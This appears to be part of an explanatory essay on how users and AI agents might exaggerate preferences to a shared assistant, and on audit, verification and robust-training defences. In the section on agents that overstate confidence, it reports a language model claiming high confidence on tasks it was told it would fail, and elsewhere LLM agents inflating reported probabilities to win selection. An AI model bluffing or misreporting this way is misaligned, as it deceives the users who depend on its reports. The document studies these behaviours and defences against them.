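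*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) tests emotion more directly, in negotiations between AI buyers and sellers. Buyers instructed to be angry got larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal. Happy buyers got smaller concessions and closed the most deals.

Anger may not carry the same risk with a shared assistant, which usually has to choose some restaurant or meeting time and can't walk away from an angry user as a seller can. If models also make larger concessions to angry users in that setting, those users might benefit without the risk. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a model might instead discount an angry message as unreasonable.

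*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) shows why it would also be hard to measure exaggeration among real users. People in disputes told a mediator, either a person or a language model, which issues mattered most to them. The researchers paid them a bonus for achieving the goals they had ranked as important, to encourage them to stick to their stated preferences. When participants stated their preferences again afterwards, the average correlation with their first answers was only 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

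Some users may have changed their minds during the dispute, and others may never have had firm preferences. So a researcher who compared users' complaints with what they said later would find many differences that weren't lies.

### AI agents that overstate their confidence

People increasingly have AI agents act for them, so how those agents tend to report information matters too. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task before the user decides whether to hand the task over. The agent earns a fee whenever it gets the task, even if it fails.

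Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself costs her 4, and handing it over costs 1. She is sure to succeed on her own, which leaves her with 6. If the agent's chance of success is $\rho$, handing the task over is better when

$$10\rho - 1 > 6$$

so she should do so only if the agent has more than a 70 percent chance. An agent with a lower chance can still get the fee by claiming to be confident.

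The agent also has to protect its reputation, since a user who catches it bluffing may not hire it again. But Arghal and colleagues prove that this incentive isn't enough to make honesty a stable outcome in their two-round model. If the user believed every confident report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation.

In one experiment, a language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't be overconfident by mistake. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, claiming high confidence on 98 percent of the tasks it would probably complete.

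In cases where the theory predicts that an agent that cares only about its fees would always bluff, the model bluffed about 72 percent of the time. Caution seems to explain this better than honesty does. When asked what it expected to earn, the model gave answers that implied a 68 percent chance that the user would accept a confident report, when she always would. A model that predicted users better might therefore bluff more.

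In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and had to judge its own chances:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 10 points | 19 points |
| Accuracy when at least 90% confident | 87% | 74% |
| Confidence gap between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |

The last row matters most to the user because the model's confidence became a much weaker guide to which answers were right. If the model had raised all its confidence figures by the same amount, she could have subtracted it. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the bluffing seen in the first test, a trusting user would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, 71 percent of that loss would remain. The office thermostat had the same problem when three people all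 requested 30 degrees.

These results come from one model given a reason to bluff, and a calculation stood in for the user. The model was also selling its own services, whereas an agent reporting to a shared assistant would speak for someone else. The best evidence on agents in that role comes from matching markets, where Hoshino and colleagues found that some agents gained at others' expense by submitting false rankings. The research on payments for fine-tuning only calculated what groups could gain by misreporting. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) offers a benchmark for the related question of whether language models can find and use profitable false votes.

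The idea that agents would exaggerate their users' dissatisfaction is still a conjecture, but there is reason to expect it, because such exaggeration is harder to detect than bluffing in the confidence game. In that game, a user who hands over a task finds out whether the agent succeeds, so bluffing carries some risk. But if an agent tells a shared assistant that its user can't bear early meetings, and the assistant schedules a later one, nobody finds out how bad the early meeting would have been.

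## How could an assistant detect exaggeration, or limit what it achieves?

An assistant can try to identify exaggerated complaints, or it can limit how much influence any complaint has. Detection is difficult because sincere complainers may far outnumber dishonest ones and because honest people often contradict themselves. It works better when a complaint rests on a verifiable fact. Limits on influence don't require the assistant to decide who is lying, but most of them weaken sincere complaints too.

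### Most flagged complaints may be sincere

Suppose 1,000 people complain about a plan, 50 of them (5 percent) are exaggerating, and a test correctly classifies 90 percent of the exaggerators and 90 percent of the honest people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sincere | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

About two in three of the flagged people are sincere, because sincere complainers outnumber exaggerators 19 to 1. If 30 percent of complainers were exaggerating, only about one in five flagged people would be sincere. A developer who doesn't know the real share of exaggerators can't tell how far to trust the flags.

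A developer could flag only people who fail two such tests. That would reduce the share of flagged people who are sincere to about 19 percent, but only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A nurse could fail both tests because working nights makes both her scores and her calendar unusual.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the assistant does next. A follow-up question takes a sincere user a few seconds to answer. If the assistant instead ignores every flagged complaint, it dismisses about two sincere ones for each exaggerated one.

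### Comparing complaints with other evidence

Chloe says she can't bear 8 a.m. calls, but her calendar shows that she goes to an 8 a.m. gym class every week. This is some evidence that she is exaggerating, since getting up for the class takes more effort than typing a complaint. The evidence is weak, though, because she may dislike early calls for reasons that don't apply to exercise, or there may be no later class. The assistant would learn more from how she copes with an actual 8 a.m. call, but it can't observe this if it always moves the call when she complains.

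Timing can also reveal exaggeration. A sincere user's score for 8 a.m. doesn't depend on whether 8 a.m. is winning, so an assistant could collect scores privately and then ask again once everyone can see the totals. A user who reports stronger dislike only after seeing 8 a.m. in the lead may be exaggerating. But the test misses people who exaggerate from the start, and it wrongly flags people who changed their minds because of a colleague's argument.

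The assistant could ask for a reason that it can check. For example, it can compare "I get home from a night shift at 7:30" with a work rota, but it can't verify "I hate mornings". This helps the nurse, but it pressures people with private reasons, such as an illness, to either disclose them or lose influence. It also favours people whose problems happen to leave records.

Patterns across many reports can also provide evidence. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studies public rankings of language models, where users vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. One defence is to flag voters whose votes always help the same model, but a sincere fan could vote the same way, just as a nurse who objects to every early meeting may be telling the truth each time. The defence also works poorly when people spread their manipulation across many accounts, because no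 single account looks unusual. In tests on more than 100,000 real votes, strategic votes making up less than 2 percent of the total could raise many models by two or three places.

### Why inconsistent answers rarely identify liars

An assistant could ask the same question twice, in different words or a week apart, and distrust anyone whose answers differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeated questions for a different purpose, to find out whether people have a preference at all. They argue that many of the judgements used in RLHF don't reflect a settled preference, because people often answer to be cooperative or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

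In two existing datasets, the same people rated similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In the first, the two scores differed by at least 15 points for 20 percent of 683 near-identical pairs. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, their scores differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. One person gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score in one wording and 0 in another.

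None of these people had an obvious reason to lie. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a preference.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that people may not notice when their answer is reversed. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to object in 91 percent of the 200 cases. Their explanations in these cases were as long as explanations of their real choices and took as long to write. If asked to justify her complaint, Chloe might therefore give a fluent reason whether or not she holds the preference.

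A deliberate liar can easily be consistent. If Chloe has decided to give 8 a.m. a 0, she can give it a 0 every time. She would pass a consistency test, while Ben, who typed his scores without much thought, would fail it.

Removing the less consistent half of the raters would also raise the average harm rating, because they gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. They didn't test whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better. Personal characteristics such as demographics and ideology explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance.

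### Checking only the claims that matter

Some claims are worth verifying even when verification is expensive. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out the best way to verify claims when several people want the same item and the decision-maker can't charge for it. Each person knows how valuable it would be to give them the item, and the decision-maker can pay to learn the truth about anyone.

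If an assistant gave a free Friday to whoever claimed the greatest need, everyone would claim the maximum. Checking the highest claim every time would stop this, but it would waste effort when all the claims are small. Under the best policy, the assistant names one person as the default and sets a threshold. If every other person's claim, minus the effort of checking it, is below the threshold, the default person gets the Friday and the assistant checks nobody. Otherwise, the assistant checks the claim that is highest after this subtraction, and the person who made it gets the Friday only if the claim is true.

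Suppose Ana is the default person, the cost of a check is 2 points and the threshold is 4. If Ben claims a need of 5 and Chloe a need of 3, Ana gets the day off without a check. If Ben claims 9 and Ana claims 7, the assistant checks Ben. If his true need is 5, he fails the check, but he would also have lost by being honest, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. Ana can't gain by exaggerating either, because she wins whatever she claims when the other claims are low, and has to pass a check to win when one of them is high.

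Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the best person to favor by default is more likely to be someone whose claims are hard to check. An assistant could therefore give the benefit of the doubt to a person whose reasons are hard to document, unless someone else claims a pressing need. The theory assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which is reasonable when checking a work rota but not when checking how much someone hates mornings.

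### How large a penalty has to be

The threat of a check is weaker if it comes after the person has already benefited. Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, analyses this case. Let $\varphi$ be the chance of winning with the lowest possible claim and $P$ the chance with a high claim. If the system checks a winning high claim with probability $Q$ and can take back a fraction $c$ of the benefit from a liar, nobody gains by exaggerating when

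$$\varphi \ge P(1 - cQ)$$

With $\varphi = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, a system that can take back the whole benefit has to check 80 percent of winning high claims. If it can take back only half, even checking all of them isn't enough, and it has to cut high claims' chance of winning to 0.2.

When there are many claimants, someone with a low claim has little chance of winning and so more reason to lie. Under Li's best policy for large groups, the system shortlists everyone whose claim is above a threshold, adds some people from below it, and draws a winner at random. It checks the winner only if their claim was above the threshold. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, also find that a random draw from such a shortlist is best for large groups. Exaggerating further doesn't help someone whose claim is already above the threshold.

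A system that can impose separate penalties has more options. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which someone who lies gets the benefit they claimed, minus the penalty multiplied by the chance of an audit. To deter a lie that gains a person $b$, the penalty has to be at least $b/p$, where $p$ is the audit probability. Chloe gained 4 points by moving the weekly call, so a penalty of 8 points would deter her if the assistant audited half of all complaints. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the penalty would have to be 40 points. An assistant has few ways to impose a penalty that large, apart from ignoring her preferences in dozens of later decisions.

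Audit mistakes make large penalties dangerous. If each audit is right only 90 percent of the time, the penalty has to rise to about 44 points, and one in every 100 sincere complaints is wrongly penalized. A sincere complainer then loses an average of 0.44 points per complaint, so people with small but real objections would do better to stay silent. Das and colleagues mention the worry that AI could wrongly cut off benefits for thousands of eligible people on suspicion of fraud. They suggest using AI to flag a limited number of cases for humans to audit.

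Audits can also focus on people with something to gain. According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, 2020), when people qualify by scoring above a threshold, the best policy is to give everyone who could benefit from lying the same chance of being audited. An assistant could similarly skip auditing complaints that didn't affect the outcome. If 5 p.m. would have won without Chloe's 0 for 8 a.m., the assistant doesn't need to check whether that 0 was honest.

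Even a good audit policy may not stop all lying. *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2024) models an administrator who audits only when suspicion justifies the expense. In the basic model, people lie just rarely enough that an audit isn't worthwhile, so the threat limits fraud without any audits. Cheaper audits or larger fines reduce how often people can lie without prompting an audit. In a case study of commuting subsidies for federal employees in Washington, where fraudulent claims totalled at least $17 million in 2006, the model predicted much less fraud at a low overall cost.

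### An audit scheme for AI agents

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* tests audits on language-model agents. Six agents each had a piece of information to offer and reported the probability that it was relevant. The system picked the two agents that reported the highest probabilities. When selection earned a reward, the agents raised their reported probabilities by an average of 0.218, and 95.8 percent of those that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so.

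The usual remedy is a scoring rule that rewards agents for accurate probabilities. This reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff. An agent near the cutoff can gain the whole reward for selection with a small lie, while the penalty grows only with the square of the lie's size. If the penalty is one point times the squared error, an agent that exaggerates by 0.05 loses only 0.0025 points.

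The proposed scheme first takes back the value of being selected, so selection alone is no longer worth lying for. It then charges each agent for the loss its selection causes the others, as the VCG mechanism does. Finally, it audits a random sample of agents, rewards those whose information proves relevant and scores their accuracy. To make up for auditing only some agents, it divides these rewards by the audit probability.

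The agents then chose their reports with a tool that showed the expected payoff of each one. With the accuracy score alone, 75.3 percent crossed the cutoff, and the full scheme reduced this to 0.8 percent. A simpler version, which takes back the value of selection and scores accuracy but doesn't charge for harm to others, reduced it to 2.1 percent. The simpler version selected exactly the right agents in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 85.5 percent for the full scheme. The full scheme did better in simulations where agents' estimates of their payoffs contained errors.

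Rare audits take less work but make payments erratic. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full audits in one task and 30 times as high in another. The guarantee holds only for agents that care about average payoffs, and it doesn't hold if agents collude. The scheme also needs an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a document was relevant.

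### Limiting what a group can gain

When claims can't be checked, a developer can limit what false ones achieve. Kim and colleagues propose a standard called population-bounded manipulability for models that vary their answers. Let $w_k$ be the share of labelers whose favourite is answer $y_k$. Whatever this group reports, the model must give $y_k$ with a probability of at most

$$\gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0,\ \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

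Therefore, only a group that includes everyone can make the model give the group's favourite every time. The closer $\gamma_1$ is to 1, the more closely a group's maximum influence matches its size.

Developers usually have pairwise comparisons, which don't reveal how many people have each favourite. But they do provide an upper limit. People whose favourite is $y_i$ prefer it to every alternative, so their share can't exceed the support $y_i$ gets against its toughest rival:

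$$u_i = \min_{y \ne y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

The method gives each answer with a probability proportional to this limit, $u_i / \sum_j u_j$.

Suppose 48 percent of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, another 32 percent rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 20 percent rank them C, B, A. If the first group falsely ranks B last, the results change as follows:

| | Everyone honest | First group ranks B last |
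|---|---|---|
| Upper limits for A, B, C | 48%, 52%, 20% | 48%, 32%, 20% |
| Chance of A under Kim and colleagues' method | 40% | 48% |
| Chance of A under RLHF without the drift penalty | 0% | 100% |

Kim and colleagues prove that a group cannot push its favourite above $u_k/(u_k + 1 - w_k)$, which is 48 percent here. In the worst case, this limit is $(w_k + 1)/2$, so $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are both one half. This guarantee is loose for small groups. A group with 2 percent of labelers has a worst-case limit of 51 percent, although its actual limit is much lower if few other people like its favourite.

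In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group could raise its favourite's chance of being chosen by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF. The average gain was 1.2 points under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no other would beat in head-to-head comparisons. It was about 0.09 points under a version of the proposed method that leans slightly towards popular options.

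A method that better resists manipulation can make less popular recommendations. In its purely proportional form, the method's choices beat a random film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. It also counts people without considering how strongly they feel, and individuals may still gain by lying. A single meeting can have only one time, so an assistant couldn't vary its answer as a chatbot can, and would have to draw lots or rotate times across meetings.

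Developers can also test a rule for weaknesses before anyone uses it. An and Du describe systems that measure regret, the most a person could have gained by misreporting, and penalise it during training. But a program has to search for the best lie, and if the search misses it, the rule looks safer than it is.

### Giving accurate people more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reduce the weight of labelers who turn out to be wrong, much as they later did with traffic reports. Each labeler reports the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer later observes which one customers prefer. After each round $t$, labeler $i$'s weight changes to

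$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t \left(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly errors reduce the weight. Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 60 percent chance that customers will prefer the first answer. Honest reports have an expected squared error of 0.24, while a report of 100 percent has one of 0.4. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the paper's formula makes $\alpha$ about 0.12. A labeler who always holds this belief and reports it honestly can then expect to finish with about seven times the weight of one who always exaggerates it.

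Hao and Duan prove that honesty gives labelers the most influence over time. The system's average error also approaches that of the best single labeler, which doesn't happen if the system averages reports or takes their median. Taking the median even rewards lying in this model, because labelers want influence for its own sake and gain by predicting where the median will fall. When people care about the outcome instead, median rules give them no reason to lie.

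The simulation used artificial labelers with randomly generated preferences, so it doesn't show how people would respond. The method also assumes that labelers' own preferences are their best guess about what customers like. Someone with unusual tastes who reports them honestly will keep failing to predict the majority and lose influence. That suits a system meant to forecast what most customers like, but not one meant to protect a minority.

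### Training that tolerates false labels

Another approach is to assume that some labels are false and limit the damage they do. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an attacker can change any fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. In related settings, the best possible guarantees worsen in proportion to $\epsilon$. *RoDiF* (2026) sets an upper estimate of the share of corrupted labels and lets training ignore up to that share.

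These methods work better against a small number of saboteurs than against ordinary users with a reason to exaggerate. If everyone exaggerates a little, there may be no honest majority to correct the rest. They may also discard honest labels just because they are unusual. If a method can discard 10 percent of labels, and people with a rare disability provide 8 percent, it could discard every label those people gave.

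Wu trained reward models on data with some preferences reversed. Randomly reversing between one-sixth and one-third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the gap between the model's scores for good and bad answers. Reversing the 30 percent of labels where the choice was closest almost eliminated the gap, while reversing the 30 percent where it was clearest left most of it intact. Strategic users would probably target close contests too, because those are the ones they can change.

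A developer might not notice. With 10 percent of labels randomly reversed, the standard accuracy measure fell by less than one percentage point.

### When one person has ten accounts

Most limits on individual influence fail if one person can create several accounts. Under an averaging rule, ten accounts have ten times the influence of one. They can also shift a median by up to five places in the order of requests, and they increase a group's apparent size under Kim and colleagues' method. Under a rule that favors the worst-off user, people don't need fake accounts to sway the result, because a single score of 0 is enough.

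Weights based on accuracy can make the problem worse. Under Hao and Duan's formula, every weight falls over time, and the honest labeler in the example would have about 5 percent of their original weight after 100 rounds. Their model has a fixed group of labelers, but if a real system gave each new account a weight of 1, a newcomer would have almost 19 times the influence of that honest labeler. To avoid this, new accounts would have to start with less weight, which would also reduce the influence of genuine newcomers.

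Fleisig and colleagues suggest verified log-ins to prevent repeat voting. This is easy in a workplace, where the employer already controls the accounts. A public chatbot would have to ask for something harder to duplicate, such as a phone number or identity document. Some people would be unable or unwilling to provide one, including those with good reason to complain anonymously.

### Users adapt to the test

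People can change how they exaggerate once they know what the assistant looks for. Suppose the assistant that schedules the weekly call decides that zeros are usually exaggerated and counts each one as a 2. Chloe's false 0 for 8 a.m. then no longer works, and 8 a.m. beats 5 p.m. by 18 points to 17. But if she also raises her score for 5 p.m. from 8 to 10, 5 p.m. wins by 19 to 18.

If the nurse were in Chloe's place and honestly scored 8 a.m. at 0 and 5 p.m. at 8, the same correction would make 8 a.m. win 18 to 17. Without it, 5 p.m. would win 17 to 16.

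Keeping the correction secret may not deter exaggerated complaints. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) finds that uncertainty can discourage lying when people don't know which way a lie will move the result, because cautious people then prefer honesty to a lie that might backfire. But users can usually guess which way a complaint will move the result, just as Colombian families could without seeing the poverty formula.

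Secrecy can also make the system's decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting increase in errors the "price of opacity" and identifies conditions under which publishing the rule is better. For example, suppose an assistant wants to give priority to people whose need is at least 6 out of 10, and sets the bar at 8 because it expects everyone to add 2 points. If the bar is public, people whose need is 6 know to claim 8, but if it is secret, some of them report 6 honestly and miss out.

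The same can happen when people infer the rule from past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to a weighted average of earlier rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply the limit on the number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where a higher $\gamma$ gives older rules more weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is ten times as high.

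People also differ in how much they can find out about a secret rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier research in which people learn about the rule from others like themselves, and groups with less information get unfair results. With a shared assistant, long-standing users could learn from experience which complaints work, while newcomers would have to guess.

An assistant can publish its rule without revealing which claims it will check. In Das and colleagues' basic model, the auditor announces the audit rates in advance, so people know how likely a check is but not whether their own claim will be checked.
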